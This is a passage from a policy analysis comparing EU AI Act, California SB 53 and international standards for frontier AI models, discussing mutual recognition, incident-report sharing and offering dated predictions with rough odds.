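The AI Act has a different provision for organizations that check products before sale. The European Commission's *Article 39* allows a foreign organization to do these checks if it meets the Act's requirements and the EU has an agreement with its country. Under the Act's introductory text, reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Commission should also pursue mutual recognition agreements. But Article 39 covers high-risk systems, such as AI built into medical devices. The rules for general-purpose models do not involve such organizations, so an American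 auditor's certificate for a frontier model would have no formal effect in the EU.

These provisions differ from reciprocity. California's clause depends on which rule a developer follows, not on the law of its home country, so a Paris company could use it as easily as one in San Francisco, and the federal government would have no obligation to California in return. Article 39 is closer to reciprocity because it requires an agreement between governments, and the other country would normally expect the EU to accept its assessors too.

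Accepting another jurisdiction's rules as equivalent makes it easier to comply with differing laws, but it gives governments little reason to legislate. This approach may be most useful between Europe and the American states. The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, but California could amend its law to accept incident reports filed under the EU Code. It would first have to check that the EU's definitions covered every incident on its own list. It would also need Brussels to pass on the reports, which contain secrets that the AI Office may have to protect.

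### What the standards bodies have agreed

Two international standards organizations, ISO and IEC, run a joint committee on AI that includes American, Chinese and European bodies. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from December 2023 and describes how an organization should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibility, assessing risks and keeping records. Outside auditors can certify that a company follows it. Also in 2023, the committee published guidance on managing AI risks, and NIST published a voluntary framework with similar steps.

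These documents concern how a company is run. A certified company could still release a model that helps people build weapons, because ISO/IEC 42001 does not limit how capable a model may be or specify which safeguards are enough. European bodies are writing more specific standards for high-risk systems, but they have fallen behind schedule. The delay was one reason for the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which simplified the Act's implementation and gave companies more time.

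An international standard for frontier models would have legal effects almost at once. The EU could turn it into a harmonized standard. Large developers in California must already explain how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks, and from January 2027 a state agency must consider such standards when it recommends changes to the law's definitions. World trade rules also require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, although lawyers could dispute whether an AI model is a product under those rules.

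The United States and the EU would still disagree about much of the content. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk in the EU but falls below the threshold in California's SB 53. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes violations of fundamental rights, which SB 53 leaves out.

The federal government is a larger obstacle than either difference. Trump opposes federal legislation on frontier safety, according to Duball, and the administration has attacked European digital rules as unfair to American companies. It has also proposed overriding state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies. If Congress overrode those laws without creating federal safety duties, the American side of any agreement would consist of promises by companies.

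### Prospects for a common standard

The answers to the five questions are mixed. American developers would gain from writing one set of reports instead of three, but the federal government would give up some freedom to set its own policy. California and New York have passed frontier AI laws, but neither state can bind the whole country, and Congress could override both laws.

Exclusion is costly for a company that would lose its European customers, but a government loses nothing by going without an AI Act. There is hardly any evidence yet on whether the rules prevent harm. Regulators would learn more from a serious accident at a company that had followed one of the rules than they do from the paperwork.

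Ties between jurisdictions offer the most room for improvement. The EU could offer something like an adequacy decision, under which developers from a country with equivalent safety law would file fewer reports or get a faster review in Europe. Other governments would then help their companies by passing such laws. But the EU would also face commercial pressure to approve weak foreign rules, as it did when it twice approved American privacy protections that its own court later found inadequate.

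A narrow agreement on incident reports has the best chance, because companies already write them and governments can share them without agreeing on how safe a model must be. A common limit on dangerous capabilities would be much harder, because someone would have to enforce it against a developer that disputed the measurement.

The following predictions are inferences, with rough odds:

1. The European Commission will have opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic under the AI Act by March 31, 2027 (about 75 percent).
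2. At least four of the six companies in the White House accord will have publicly named an outside auditor or evaluator by January 31, 2027 (about 60 percent). Anthropic and OpenAI already work with several, but the accord does not require anyone to publish a name.
3. The EU will not have fined any company under its rules for general-purpose models by December 31, 2027 (about 85 percent). Its investigations of large technology companies usually take longer than a year.
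4. Congress will not have enacted a law that requires outside audits of frontier models by December 31, 2027 (about 85 percent). A serious accident would be the likeliest reason for a change.
5. Among the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, none outside the EU will have a binding duty on developers to evaluate general-purpose models in force by December 31, 2027 (about 75 percent).
6. The EU will not formally accept compliance with American federal or state rules in place of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models by December 31, 2027 (about 95 percent).
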